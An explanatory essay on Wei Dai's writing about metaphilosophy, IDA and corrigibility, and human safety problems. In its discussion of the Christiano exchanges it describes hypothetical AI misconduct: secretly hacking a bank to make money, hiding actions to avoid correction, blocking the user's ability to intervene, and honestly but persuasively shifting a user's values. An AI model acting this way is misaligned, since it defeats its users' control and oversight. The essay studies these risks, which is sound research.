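# Wei Dai on metaphilosophy, human safety problems and AI alignment

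## Why Wei Dai asks how philosophy works, 2010 to 2019

Wei Dai is a computer engineer who wrote the Crypto++ cryptographic library and in 1998 proposed b-money, an early design for a digital currency. He has also contributed to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. For many years he has written about the risks of advanced AI, mostly on LessWrong, a discussion site for reasoning and AI, and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Much of this writing concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what the people who build or use them intend. Dai worries that solving alignment might not be enough if those people hold mistaken philosophical views and a powerful AI acts on them. This worry led him to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how people make progress in it, and how an AI could be made to do it well. He was still discussing it in Forethought's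 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), which covers whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

### From the philosophy of science to metaphilosophy

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai recalled how he came to the subject. At about ten he was interested in science, and at about fifteen in the scientific method, which meant the philosophy of science. At about twenty he thought probability theory had more or less answered the philosophers' questions. On this view a belief is a degree of confidence, evidence revises it by a fixed rule, and the starting point is a "universal prior", a formal way of favouring simple hypotheses. Some puzzles remained, such as what probability people should assign to being one copy of themselves and not another, or to anything at all after they have forgotten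 part of their evidence. He and others made some progress on these questions but did not settle them.

At twenty-five, Dai asked where probability comes from and, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found the answer in decision theory. He also suspected that an AI would need the right decision theory, but that also proved hard to finish. By thirty-five he was asking where decision theory had come from. It seemed to have come from philosophers doing philosophy, which nobody could describe well enough to program. Dai estimates that each step lost 90 to 99 per cent of the people interested in the previous one.

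### A reasoner that cannot doubt its prior

Dai first described the problem at length in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). He wrote that to build a powerful AI that is good for humanity, people must either solve most of the open problems of philosophy themselves or work out what philosophy is and program an AI to do it, and that they have decades to do either. He was not optimistic about either option, but thought the second was slightly easier, or at least less tried.

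He then argues that human philosophy works surprisingly well, citing progress in probability and decision theory. People began with no concept of probability, then studied gambling, and later developed subjective probability and expected utility maximisation (choosing the action with the highest total value when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability). They then developed the universal prior, and finally came to suspect that both it and expected utility maximisation are wrong or incomplete. A commenter added that philosophy gets little credit for such progress because a question with a definite answer moves to mathematics or science, and Dai agreed.

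The suspicion about the universal prior matters most to his argument, because he thinks an AI built on that prior could never come to share it. The prior works as follows. Take every program that a universal computer can run and give a program of length n bits the weight 2^−n. The probability of a sequence of observations is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with that sequence. Short programs count for most, which is a version of Occam's razor. If each program stands for a possible world, a world that no program can simulate is missing from the list and has probability zero. Bayes' rule, which governs how the agent learns, cannot repair the omission:

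P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

When P(hypothesis) is zero the result is zero, whatever the evidence.

In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) had already turned this into a story. Aliens offer to sell sealed boxes that solve the halting problem by reporting whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. No ordinary computer can do this for all programs. The aliens provide a free sample that answers one query an hour, and Earth's best scientists can find no fault in it. People are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses the universal prior, so it declares such boxes impossible and attributes the correct answers to chance.

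A stronger prior has the same problem with a more powerful device. If the programs on the list may themselves consult a halting box, the new prior gives zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem for *those* programs. Dai had earlier proposed dropping programs and measuring simplicity by the length of a description in formal set theory. That prior allows for halting boxes, but not for a device that decides the truth of every set-theoretic statement, because such a device has no finite description in the theory. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) he generalised the point. For any prior P, "the smallest integer to which P gives less than some absurdly small probability" is a short description of an integer, so a prior that truly favoured short descriptions would have given that integer a higher probability.

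Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, thought the story of the fraud-detecting AI misread the prior. The programs on the list are ways of predicting observations, and if a human brain is computable, the human way of predicting the box is among them. When the human's forecasts succeed, that program gains weight. Another commenter pointed out that the prior also allows for a computable imitation of the box, one that is right about every program with a halting proof below some astronomical length. No test that fits inside the universe could distinguish it from the real box. So the AI could come to rely on the box while holding a slightly wrong theory of it, and one reader who had defended the simple version of Dai's claim withdrew it.

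Dai answered with a betting game. The sequence to predict has 0s at positions given by the "busy beaver" numbers, which grow faster than any program can compute, and 1s everywhere else. After seeing some of the 0s, an agent with the universal prior keeps betting on 0 at positions that are easy to calculate from the last one, such as its double. It loses those bets and also misses the next 0. A human who has guessed the pattern avoids the bad bets. One commenter objected that the human starts with a hint. Dai admitted that how anyone would guess the pattern unaided is a deep problem. But he replied that people usually defend the universal prior by saying it does at least as well in the long run as any computable rival, including one with a hint, and the game shows that this holds only in computable worlds. Yudkowsky allowed that a reasoner using symbolic descriptions might make better decisions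 in such a world, though not better predictions of what it would see.

The flaw is therefore narrower than the alien story suggests, and Dai asked in 2012 whether the universal prior might be good enough in practice. The flaw still supports his argument, because people found it by thinking about the prior, and the agent's procedure has no step in which it would do the same.

### Why evolution is a poor explanation

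If a highly intelligent mind can lack philosophical ability, it is odd that humans have any. Evolution does not plan ahead, and it is hard to see how a talent for decision theory helped foragers or early farmers to survive. Dai lists three possible explanations in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. Nearly all possible minds might have the ability, with utility maximisers a rare exception; evolution might have produced it as a by-product of something else; or humans might just have been lucky.

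Commenters mostly favoured the view that philosophical ability is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. One rewrote the post as a parody about astronomy, in which it is equally mysterious that creatures whose ancestors had no need for telescopes discovered galaxies. Eyes that evolved for other uses, such as spotting predators at dusk, can also see stars. The best objection was that evolution selected people for telling stories and winning political arguments, and that minds selected for those abilities should be able to do philosophy, "albeit not terribly well", which is about how well people do it.

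I find little in Dai's post to set against that as an account of human history, but it is less useful to an engineer. If philosophical ability is a side effect of arguing in small groups of primates, nobody knows whether training an AI on quite different tasks would have the same side effect, or whether the AI would become persuasive without gaining the rest of the ability. Some errors are hidden from the agent that makes them, as happens with an agent that uses the universal prior. In the comments, Dai wondered why humans seem to have so few of these errors, and whether a single ability to philosophise overcomes them all, given enough intelligence. A commenter thought it just as likely that people use so many unrelated rules of thumb that the rules never all fail in the same place. On the first view, an AI either has the ability or lacks it, while on the second it could have most of the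 human rules of thumb and still miss errors that humans would notice.

### Seven descriptions of philosophy

Nine years later Dai still had no theory of philosophy, but in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (February 2019) he described seven overlapping ways of looking at it. The simplest is that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions, meaning questions they have no established method for answering. On this view, an AI's designers have no method to program and no known correct answers to train it on. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a later attempt to specify such reasoning for machines, starts from much the same definition.

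Dai attributes the confusion that some questions cause to distributional shift, a change from the conditions in which a system was trained or tested to conditions in which its behaviour is unknown. Machine-learning systems, he says, extrapolate more or less at random when this happens. Humans sometimes notice the unfamiliarity and feel confused, for instance when they ask whether insects deserve moral concern. An AI that philosophises would therefore need a way to detect unfamiliar cases and a principled way to proceed when it finds one. A commenter thought the detection was simple. An agent that has seen a coin land heads a thousand times and then sees tails becomes less certain, and that loss of certainty *is* confusion. That may be right, but the agent can only spread its doubt over hypotheses it already has, and the coin example doesn't show how it could find new ones.

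Dai next describes philosophy as slow, general-purpose problem solving. It may work on any question, but humanity has spent centuries or millennia on some problems without reaching a final answer. An AI that copied the human procedure at the human pace would meet new situations long before it knew what to think of them. Dai also thinks this slowness is why people have done best by using philosophy to develop methods, such as logic and the philosophy of science, instead of using it to settle each mathematical or scientific question. Metaphilosophy would similarly develop a method for philosophy itself, which a machine could then run quickly.

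Two commenters objected to this hope. One held that philosophers are good at posing questions and breaking them into pieces for the sciences, but bad at answering them, so an AI with that skill would still need some other way to reach conclusions. The other doubted that anyone can solve metaphilosophy before solving many ordinary philosophical problems, since automating a task is usually harder than doing it. People walked long before they built robots that walk. Dai replied that humans can already do philosophy, though slowly, just as they could walk before they built such robots. He added that a programmer who gives an AI a good decision theory need not understand each decision the AI will face. But he did not expect success before human-level AI arrived. He thought the work had a small chance of a large benefit and was worth attempting, partly because failure would be evidence that the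 problem is hard. Without such evidence, he saw no way to persuade people to accept drastic measures like stopping technological progress.

The other three descriptions concern whether and how philosophy ends. Dai expects it to be a very hard computational problem, whether difficulty is measured in computing time or rounds of argument. It also looks like an interminable debate. A mathematical proof settles a dispute because checking it is quick even when finding it is not, but any philosophical argument may be refuted by a later one, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds is enough. This is a problem for proposals to train AIs by having them argue for a set number of rounds before a judge. Finally, Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical machine, devised by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can go back and edit its output. The machine solves a problem if it makes finitely many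 edits and the last version is correct, but an observer never knows whether the current version is the last. An AI that reasoned this way might be guaranteed to reach the truth eventually and still do terrible damage by acting on an answer it had yet to correct.

If humanity's philosophical tradition is such a machine, and the only one available, anyone who understood it could build copies. Until then, Dai writes, people can protect it, either by coordinating to stop technological progress or by having AIs take their goals from simulated humans in a safe virtual environment, or they can train a model to imitate it. To show why imitation is risky, he divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden mental state that changes how a person will propose and evaluate in future. He thinks machine learning might capture how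 people evaluate ideas, but doubts that it could capture how they propose them, because there is too little training data, or the hidden state, because nobody can observe it.

The doubt about proposing arguments looks weak now that language models can produce them in any quantity. The doubt about hidden state has held up better, because published philosophy records what people concluded and much less of how their judgement changed along the way. A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, comparing them with one another and with human reasoning kept out of the training data, and acting only when most of the models predict no disaster. Dai thought this much riskier than understanding the reasoning process or protecting it, because the models could all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought of yet and so nobody would test for.

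### The argument from philosophical difficulty

In the same month Dai turned these concerns into a short argument about AI risk, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Its premise is that a good long-term future requires getting many philosophical questions right, and that these are hard for humans. Dai asks how things could still go well, assuming everything else about the AI works. He answers in general terms that every route to a good outcome is likely to go wrong somewhere, because of human failings, competition and the difficulty of coordinating. Most of the specific weaknesses of these routes come from his other posts and from the comments.

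Wei Dai first saw three ways to prepare an AI for philosophical problems. People could solve all the important problems beforehand and program in the solutions, but they would have to solve within decades what philosophers have failed to solve for centuries. They could solve metaphilosophy, understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in, but hardly anyone was trying. Or they could have the AI learn philosophy from humans or simulations of them, but the hidden state would make this difficult, and there would be no way to check the copy.

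Other people later proposed two more routes, which made Dai slightly more hopeful. In one, humanity stops technological progress after developing AI but before colonising space, and spends thousands or millions of years on a "long reflection". Dai thought this would probably need at least a hundred years, and that strategically a hundred is not very different from a million, since every competitor has to hold back in either case. The other route relies on AI that is corrigible in the researcher Paul Christiano's broad sense, meaning that it is disposed to help its users, keep them informed and in control, and accept correction. Users who care about philosophy would stay safe and keep their share of the universe until they had worked out the answers. This works only if enough users care about philosophy, their values survive the wait, and nobody causes a catastrophe through ignorance in the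 meantime.

One commenter called the list an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had never claimed it was complete, and that if every plausible approach people can find looks difficult, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. The same commenter argued more persuasively that AI safety could perhaps manage without firm foundations, since quantum electrodynamics became the most precise physical theory while remaining, by his account, mathematically inconsistent. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because physicists had experiments showing that the inconsistent theory worked.

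A different reader asked whether a *pretty good* future needs so much philosophy, even if the best possible one does. I think this question is the main crux. Dai conceded a significant chance that humanity will get lucky and the necessary philosophy will turn out to be easy, but he would not rely on it. They also disagreed partly over what counts as good. The reader would be content with happy descendants, whereas Dai also cares about what those descendants might fail to achieve, such as influence over larger universes than ours, if that is possible and worthwhile. The reader eventually accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as a reason to think that efforts without it are doomed, which seems to be about as much as the premise supports on its own.

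Even so, AI could make matters worse by speeding up technology more than philosophy. Dai expected this because experiments expose errors in technical work, so developers can optimize it aggressively with machine learning, and because the market pays for technical skill. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, was less sure. He pointed out that philosophical writing is plentiful and easy to train on, and that humans are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave a machine more room to improve. Dai asked in reply how anyone without a theory of philosophy would know whether the machine's help was misleading them.

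### If ethics has no correct answers

Dai has never assumed that ethics has correct answers. In 2010 he wrote that objective truth in ethics either does not exist or is much harder to find than in decision theory, where a mistake seems to be a mistake for any mind. If he is right about decision theory, an AI could still get some philosophy wrong even if ethics has no correct answers, because it could reason badly about probability and choice. A commenter who returned to the post eight years later questioned whether decision theory is universal in this way, suggesting that philosophical skill may be nearly universal while the ideas it produces are as peculiar to humans as their ethics.

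Whether the premise holds then depends largely on what "no correct answers" means. Yudkowsky's view, as Dai summarises it, identifies morality with a huge computation particular to human minds. On that view, no answer exists independently of human minds, but an AI can still get the computation wrong, so the premise holds almost unchanged.

The problem is harder if no way of reflecting is better than any other. A commenter on the 2023 post thought it plausible that there is no correct metaphilosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai said that he had entertained the idea himself and wished more people would study it. Another reader argued that this possibility makes the work more urgent. A smarter AI cannot discover a correct method if none exists, so people would have to decide which methods they endorse before they hand anything over. I think that is right, but people would then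 be choosing a method rather than discovering one, and it is unclear who gets to choose. Dai has since written that agreement on values seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepts it. If no method is correct, it is hard to see what could convince everyone, and people who disagree would have to bargain.

On ethical questions, people need not accept the premise if they want their present values carried out and do not care what they would think after reflecting well. The premise requires only that people would mind finding out too late that they had been wrong by their own standards, even if they do not believe in objective morality.

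## The exchange with Paul Christiano over corrigible AI, 2018 to 2019

If nobody can program philosophical competence into an AI, people might still build one that leaves them in charge while they work out the answers to philosophical questions. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had a detailed plan for this, and in 2018 Dai questioned him about it at length. They argued over whether an AI could safely learn to be corrigible, and then over how much a corrigible AI would protect its user's values.

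### Christiano's plan

Christiano's training method, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is meant for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. A human answers a question with the help of a model M, for instance by splitting the question into parts, giving the parts to copies of M and combining the answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for this team of human and model. The developers train a new model to imitate the team, give the human copies of the new model, and repeat:

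M₁ imitates Amp(M₀), M₂ imitates Amp(M₁), and so on.

Ideally, each model is about as capable as a human working with a team of the previous models, but much faster. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that improved by learning to imitate the results of its own search. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried the method on algorithmic problems and found that it learned complex behaviour efficiently without external reward. The experiments didn't test whether the resulting AI stays safe.

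Safety depends on the overseer, the human (with or without AI assistants) whose judgement trains the AI. Christiano assumed that many copies of a sensible person would cooperate honestly. But a clever argument might persuade one copy to sabotage the work, and the same argument would persuade all the others. He called any series of messages with this effect an attack. His remedy was security amplification, which breaks each question into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

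To say what "simple" means, he imagined a person inventing questions at random by any method that isn't actively malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability of arriving at question Q, the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so a complex question is one that people would rarely hit on by chance. Half of the time, the person invents a larger question first and then picks one of the N smaller questions that come up in answering it. If a piece Q′ comes up in answering several larger questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

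µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

"When did this happen?" is such a piece, since it comes up in many historical inquiries. The piece is simpler than the question it came from if that question contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum. With N = 16 the limit is 1/32, so the piece must leave out about five bits of information about the original question. The overseers keep splitting until the pieces are too simple to split. If every attack is more complex than these final pieces, the overseers can deal with an attack without any of them reading the whole of it.

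Christiano offered this definition of complexity as a start, and was sure it was not the right one. He calculated that ten people could write about two million test questions a year. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions.

### The basin of attraction

Christiano's optimism also rested on corrigibility. Nate Soares and colleagues had used the word in 2015 for an agent that accepts shutdown, does not deceive people and keeps its safety measures working. In *Corrigibility*, first posted in June 2017, Christiano used it "in the broadest possible sense". His corrigible AI keeps its users informed and accepts correction. It also helps them clarify their preferences and keep control of their resources, and ensures that it will continue to do so.

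Christiano expected this of any AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. Such an AI turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it off. It doesn't need to know the overseer well to predict this, or to predict that the overseer would object to a lie. He thought it much more fragile to build an AI that shares the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only to serve them, since a slight difference in values would make the two adversaries.

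Christiano also argued that corrigibility has a basin of attraction, a set of starting points from which a system corrects its errors and moves towards the same end state. An AI with a slightly distorted idea of its overseer's preferences can still tell that the overseer would like the distortion fixed, so it helps to fix it and builds successors that are less distorted. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. The AI's values may shift a little with each round of IDA, but as long as it stays corrigible it will try to correct the shift. He granted that a *learned* disposition to be corrigible could still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

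*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) challenges the idea at this point. Engineers who test a cargo ship on a lake can fix every leak they find and still know little about how it will fare in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, an AI that wants to help its developers find its flaws can only guess which ones will appear once it has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. In 2018, Dai objected to an earlier step, doubting that an AI could learn corrigibility from small pieces at all.

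### What small tasks leave out

Dai had already used translation to show a problem with breaking tasks up. A bilingual person can translate a sentence without being able to say how, because the knowledge is stored in the brain's connections and is used only when the person reads the whole sentence. An overseer who sees a few words at a time cannot use that knowledge. Christiano accepted this. After enough rounds, he wrote, the system might know no French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He called this an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common queries, and hoped that a large enough group of them could learn the rest from the outside world.

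In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argues that the loss includes much more than skills like translation. People who break up a request rely on three kinds of knowledge that they cannot fully put into words: understanding of what the request means, competence in carrying it out, and corrigibility, which is knowing how to be helpful while keeping the user in control. Christiano had proposed a way to live with the loss of competence, and Dai asks whether it would also work for understanding and corrigibility.

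Dai thinks it probably wouldn't, because a reader with a shallow grasp of a language often fails to notice that a sentence is ambiguous. The impoverished overseer would therefore take requests too literally without realising it. To see what would happen to corrigibility, Dai considers what he does when he tries to be corrigible himself. He builds a model of the user from the available information and what he knows about people in general, and uses it to interpret the request. He then looks for a course of action that balances the request, the user's values and, most importantly, the user's control. Much of this depends on information and judgement that he can't reach by introspection, so he couldn't write it down as a set of small steps.

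The system might make up the loss by studying texts and recordings and by questioning people. Dai objects that if the overseers contribute only literal-minded labour, it is unclear why anyone should use them instead of training a model directly on the outside material. He also argues that questioning people brings back the original dilemma, because large questions might corrupt the people who answer them, so that the AI learns a corrupted idea of helpfulness, while small questions would not bring out what those people know. He concludes that an AI cannot learn corrigibility safely, "at least not in a way that's clear to me".

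Developers have since mostly trained models directly. Today's language models learn from whole texts and are seldom as literal-minded as the overseer Dai described, but this training lacks the protection that Christiano wanted to get by breaking tasks into small pieces.

One commenter suggested that AI researchers, given plenty of time, could train the overseers to spot ambiguities. Dai replied that people who can't use their native judgement would be "human transistors" carrying out someone else's algorithm, and asked why the researchers shouldn't run the algorithm on a computer instead. Christiano mainly answered that the algorithm might work but be hopelessly slow, and that IDA could then train a fast approximation of it. He also thought that people can express more than hand-written code can, even when they see only small inputs. But he agreed that no small core of reasoning would detect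 ambiguities reliably.

### Misreading the user

As an example of the mistakes he feared, Dai imagined asking his AI to make some money and having it hack into his bank undetectably, not knowing that this violated his morals. Christiano did not consider this incorrigible. He wrote that it would be if the AI hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it reduced the usual ways of keeping people informed. He saw merely misunderstanding the user as a failure of competence. He thought a competent AI would probably avoid this mistake, and that the mistake was too mild to push the AI out of the basin of corrigibility.

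Corrigibility is easier to learn under this definition, because the AI doesn't have to understand its user well as long as it doesn't work against correction. But the AI still needs some understanding, because Christiano's plan also requires it to be competent enough to get into the basin of attraction.

One of Christiano's own examples shows that avoiding incorrigible behaviour also takes skill. An overseer asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values V, and then asks which behaviour is best according to V. This can go wrong even though both questions look harmless, because V is only an estimate and the plan that serves it best may include stopping the user from correcting it. Christiano would have the overseer ask what to do *given that V is the best guess about the user's values*, and reject any step that takes away the user's power to intervene. Even when asking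 for the fastest way to make toast, the overseer should ask for a corrigible way. He admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer must do to stay corrigible.

Christiano hoped to find a core of reasoning that never optimises in incorrigible ways and that becomes more competent with each round, including at modelling the user. Dai then wrote that he had "seriously misunderstood" what Christiano meant by "corrigibility". In his defence, he cited the 2017 definition, under which the AI helps users clarify their preferences and keep control of their resources, which seems to require a nearly human ability to model people. Christiano explained that he had meant that the AI helps to the best of its abilities, whatever those are. He called Dai's post a "reasonable but not decisive" objection to his current thinking. Dai later added a note at the top of the post, warning that his use of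 "corrigibility" isn't quite the same as Christiano's.

The change of definition left open how badly an AI may misread its user and still count as aligned. Christiano called an AI aligned if it was trying to do what its user wants, and it can be trying even when it is wrong about what that is. Dai asked how wrong it could be before it no longer counted as trying. One case they discussed was "mindcrime", in which an AI harms conscious beings that it simulates, here because it hasn't realised that its user would care. Christiano had no formal definition and thought it more urgent to make progress on the problem. Dai worried that people who heard that a method achieves "alignment" might think this meant more than Christiano intended and make serious policy errors.

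They also discussed metaphilosophy. Dai thought that IDA would start with an improvised way of learning values, probably worse than the one people are born with, and might then be worse than people at improving it. Christiano replied that an AI trained this way could admit ignorance or hand the question to some other process. Dai pointed out that an AI needs some philosophical competence to recognise when it should do that. If the AI lacks it, the user needs enough to know when to overrule the AI. So corrigibility reduces how much philosophy an AI has to know, but someone still has to judge philosophical arguments well.

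### An honest AI that changes its user's mind

Dai's other main objection applies even to an AI that is corrigible in Christiano's sense. He raised it in April 2018 under *The limits of corrigibility*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2018). Armstrong imagines a valet whose ageing billionaire employer wants to look through the family photographs before writing his will. The valet can influence who inherits by choosing which photographs to put on top. A representative selection seems fair, but if the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, which he misremembers, it is unclear which version of him the valet should obey. And if the billionaire asks to learn what makes a good charity, almost any lesson will shape his later values.

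Armstrong concluded that an AI making powerful, long-term decisions must work out human values before it can be corrigible, and that corrigibility adds little once it has done so. He still thought weaker forms of corrigibility could help people who use AIs as advisers in the meantime.

Christiano thought users could detect manipulation by questioning the AI. If it said it was trying to make the user believe something, the user could tell it to stop. If it lied, further questions would expose inconsistencies unless it kept up an elaborate set of lies, which would plainly be incorrigible. Armstrong objected that true answers can also mislead. An AI that was manipulating someone as they wrote their will could truthfully say that it was helping them write it.

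In Dai's example, the AI openly tells Christiano that he probably ought to value X, and offers to go through the most important arguments for and against. But its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and in making the arguments easy to understand it also makes them very convincing. Christiano asks questions, gets honest answers, notices nothing wrong and adopts a mistaken value. His test does not help because the AI has no hidden purpose.

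Dai then asked whether a corrigible AI answers to the original user, with the values that person had before the conversation, or to the current one. If it answers to the original user, corrigibility has no basin of attraction, because nothing pushes the AI back towards the original values once it has talked the user out of them. If it answers to the current user, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it, because the AI helps shape the values it is supposed to track.

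Christiano chose the current user and accepted that the basin could move. He wrote that the AI should influence the user's values in the way the user wants, so that people who use it are no worse off than they would be with normal reflection. It could also be careful about irreversible commitments. People who must settle a moral question in a hurry may get it wrong with or without an AI, and he wasn't hoping to eliminate that risk.

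Dai feared that an AI's small errors about how users want their values to change could compound. Many users have only a vague idea of what changes they want, so he thought the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the outcome. He also thought that caution about values might not work well while everything else was changing fast. He wanted an AI as competent in morality and philosophy as in science, technology and persuasion, but denied that he was asking for an infallible one.

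By the end, Christiano agreed with Dai that corrigibility does not solve three problems Dai had listed: protecting people from value drift caused by AI (change in their values that they would not endorse on good reflection), deciding what an AI should do when its user has no clear idea of how to change, and making AI good at helping with moral questions. Christiano thought these were worth listing explicitly but gave them significantly lower priority than alignment. Among problems outside alignment, he worried more that AI would give people destructive technologies without making them better at coordinating, and that it would help them build further AIs that existing alignment methods don't cover.

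They also disagreed about how serious value drift would be. Dai expected superintelligent AIs to mediate most or all human interaction, and so to affect values more than any other technology. Christiano agreed that the effect would be larger than that of past changes. But he thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the last few centuries had altered values in *unendorsed* ways more than AI will, partly because an aligned AI would try to limit the disruption. That reason assumes that the AI can tell which changes its user would endorse, but Dai's example was about an AI that cannot.

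### Rohin Shah's objections

In February 2019 Rohin Shah was preparing a newsletter comment on Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, which lists routes to a good future. Shah was most optimistic about the corrigible AI route, which he thought would "just work" if enough overseers cared about getting philosophy right. Dai asked how that route would deal with AIs that corrupt people's values, by accident or because someone uses them to do so.

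Shah treated deliberate corruption as a matter of incentives, which policy might change. He thought accidental corruption could be avoided because overseers who care about philosophy will think about value drift, and a corrigible AI will try not to cause it if they make their concern clear. Dai doubted that the overseers would be in charge. Competition pushes companies to sell AIs that obey their customers, who may be neither cautious nor interested in philosophy. If the AIs answered to the overseers or their companies instead, those people would hold tremendous power, which also corrupts. An AI that is unsure what to do must also ask questions, which might themselves corrupt whoever answers them.

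Shah hoped most of the power would stay with overseers, though he agreed this was a problem too. He thought the AI could hold back dangerous questions while it helped people develop a theory of value corruption. He also argued that these risks exist without AI, since a human who thought of a corrupting question unaided would presumably be corrupted as well. Dai found it reasonable to say that AI makes the problem more urgent without being its main source. He would still worry about human failings in a world without AI, but he thought moral progress would have a better chance of keeping up.

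Shah also asked why people should work on metaphilosophy now if a corrigible AI could later help them with it. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI built before people had made much progress on it probably wouldn't help much. Shah saw no reason to believe this, and Dai seems to assume what he needs to show.

Dai's argument about timing is better. If an AI corrupts its user's values early on, a corrigible AI will keep serving the corrupted values, and nobody may want to change them back. He preferred an AI that could distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or a hybrid design that also refers to idealised humans, because either might undo the damage later. Shah remained optimistic, but removed the claim from his newsletter because he had no good arguments for it.

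### Accepting updates and influencing values

Dai has not changed his mind about IDA. His November 2025 post *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists corrigibility and IDA separately among the ideas whose problems he has tried to explain. In the discussion, Dai wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of his objections to IDA and had attempted to solve them, but Dai was not convinced that the solutions really work. He gave no new argument there, so his arguments against IDA are still those from the earlier exchanges.

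Recent formal work on corrigibility is mostly about whether an AI will accept correction. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. To construct such a goal, Hudson has the AI predict how much reward each action would bring if the AI could reject updates without penalty, and then choose actions by that prediction, without planning for later rewards. The AI gains nothing by resisting, because the prediction already assumes that the updates fail. In Hudson's tests, which were navigation puzzles and coding tasks for language models, the systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal. But an AI with such a goal could persuade its user of a mistaken value and then accept an update based on it.

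*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also aims for an AI that stays open to correction, shutdown and modification, without specifying all of human value. It ranks deference to humans, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact above performance on the task. Truthfulness does not rule out Dai's example, because the AI in it tells the truth. The limit on impact might rule it out, if a change in the user's values counts as an impact.

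*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) uses a still narrower definition. It leaves out non-deception and requires only that agents respond properly to shutdown requests and not try to prevent them in specified circumstances. An AI that talked its user out of asking for shutdown might break this rule, but one that changed the user's views on ethics would not. These definitions leave open how an AI may influence the values of the person who corrects it, which Dai and Christiano had agreed in 2018 to treat as a separate problem.

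## Why Wei Dai thinks humans are themselves unsafe, 2018 to 2022

Keeping an AI open to correction helps only if the people who correct it have sound judgement. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, an entry in a wiki of research notes, quotes a description of humans as a "really badly designed AI". In that description, nobody understands the AI's architecture, its code is tangled and full of security holes, and it doesn't know its ultimate goals. It is safe only in the sense that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

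Dai calls these weaknesses human safety problems: human values or judgement can fail when people meet situations, powers or arguments they are not adapted to. Issawiki gives the example of a cleaning robot that is trained in a factory and may behave dangerously in an office. A person may judge just as badly in an unfamiliar situation, and gaining power may be one. A pessimistic view, also described on Issawiki, is that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others about as powerful as themselves. If so, an AI that faithfully imitated this friendliness would become unfriendly as it gained power, even if nobody manipulated it.

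Dai had thought of human failings as something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The comparison led him to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, and often behave badly outside it. He was puzzled that safety researchers, who knew these problems well in machines, so rarely discussed them in people.

Rohin Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it looks. The machine-learning systems of the time failed on inputs very close to their training data, whereas human reasoning has coped with environments far from the one in which it evolved. People can also reason explicitly, which should help them notice when a quick intuition is wrong. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, but replied that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe.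 He suggested Nazism and cults as cases where people had got past this check in others, and doubted that it would hold against anything that searched harder for weaknesses. Shah's evidence shows that people can cope with many new situations, but few of those situations came from someone looking for the ones people handle worst.

### Idealised humans as a safer standard

In December 2018 Dai published three short ideas about what human safety problems mean for AI design. One was that designers shouldn't start by assuming humans are safe and then try to prove, step by step, that a team of humans stays safe as it adds more powerful AIs. The case for Christiano's IDA has roughly this form. Dai thought designers had an obligation not to make human safety problems worse and an opportunity to reduce them. They could shift power from humans to AIs built from the start to be safe, or use AI to strengthen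 people's own safety mechanisms, such as moral and philosophical reflection.

A commenter objected that reflection is the dangerous part, because someone may reason from a grand theory of society to killing a whole class of people, even though it feels intuitively wrong. Dai answered with the example of a computer game in which sentient creatures have accidentally evolved. He asked whether it is all right to shut the game down, and whether it matters if the player saves it first or if identical creatures are living in another copy. People have no experience of such cases on which to base their intuitions, and leaving every copy running isn't a safe default, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Dai concluded that people should use intuition and reflection as checks on each other.

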